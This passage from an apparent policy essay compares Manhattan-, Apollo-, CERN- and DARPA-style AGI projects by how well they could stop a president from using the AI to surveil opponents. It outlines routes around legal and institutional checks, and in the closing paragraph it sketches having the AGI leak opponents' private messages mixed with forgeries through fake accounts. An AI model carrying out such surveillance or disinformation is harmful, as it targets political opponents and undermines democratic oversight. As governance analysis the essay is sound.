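The Manhattan model has the fewest people who could object. The defense secretary and the general have a duty to refuse illegal orders, but the president could replace them until someone agreed. In 1973 Nixon's attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate, and the next official in line did it. The operators would be an even weaker check. They would be legally free to refuse an illegal order, but compartmentalization means they might not recognize it, because the task could reach them as a routine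 search for foreign spies.

A civilian administrator on the Apollo model could respond to an order to spy on people by saying that the agency had no legal power to do so. The administrator and the agency's lawyers could also tell Congress about the order. This would be a real obstacle if the agency held the only copy of the AI's weights. But under a defense exception like NASA's, the military or an intelligence agency would probably have a copy too. The president could then send the order there instead, and the civilian agency's officials could truthfully testify that they had never received it.

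Under the CERN model, the president would have no authority to give the project orders, even as leader of the host state, because the Director-General may not take instructions from a government. Seizing the project would be far more visible than phoning a general. But each member might have its own access to the finished model for domestic work. The president could then use the national account, and the Council would not know how unless it checked members' requests to the model. Some members might prefer not to check if they expected their own requests to go unchecked in return.

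With DARPA, the result depends on whether the president gives the order before or after the model is handed over to a military service or agency. Before the handover, a university or company has the model and can refuse, as Anthropic did, and face similar consequences. It can also go to court in its own name. After the handover, the order goes through that service or agency, as in a Manhattan-style project. Congress might close such a program once it became public, as it closed Total Information Awareness, but copies of the software could survive elsewhere.

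The four project models differ very little in how the president could use the AGI's results. A prosecution would need prosecutors, who could refuse to bring charges, a judge, who could throw out illegally obtained evidence, and usually a jury, which could acquit. They might not learn of the AGI's part in the case, however. A tax investigation would need officials with a legal duty to report the White House's request. But the president could avoid all these people by having the AGI publish the opponents' private messages, mixed with forged ones, through fake accounts. The operators who had run the search could do this too. The victims would see the messages at the same time as everyone else and would struggle to prove who had released them.
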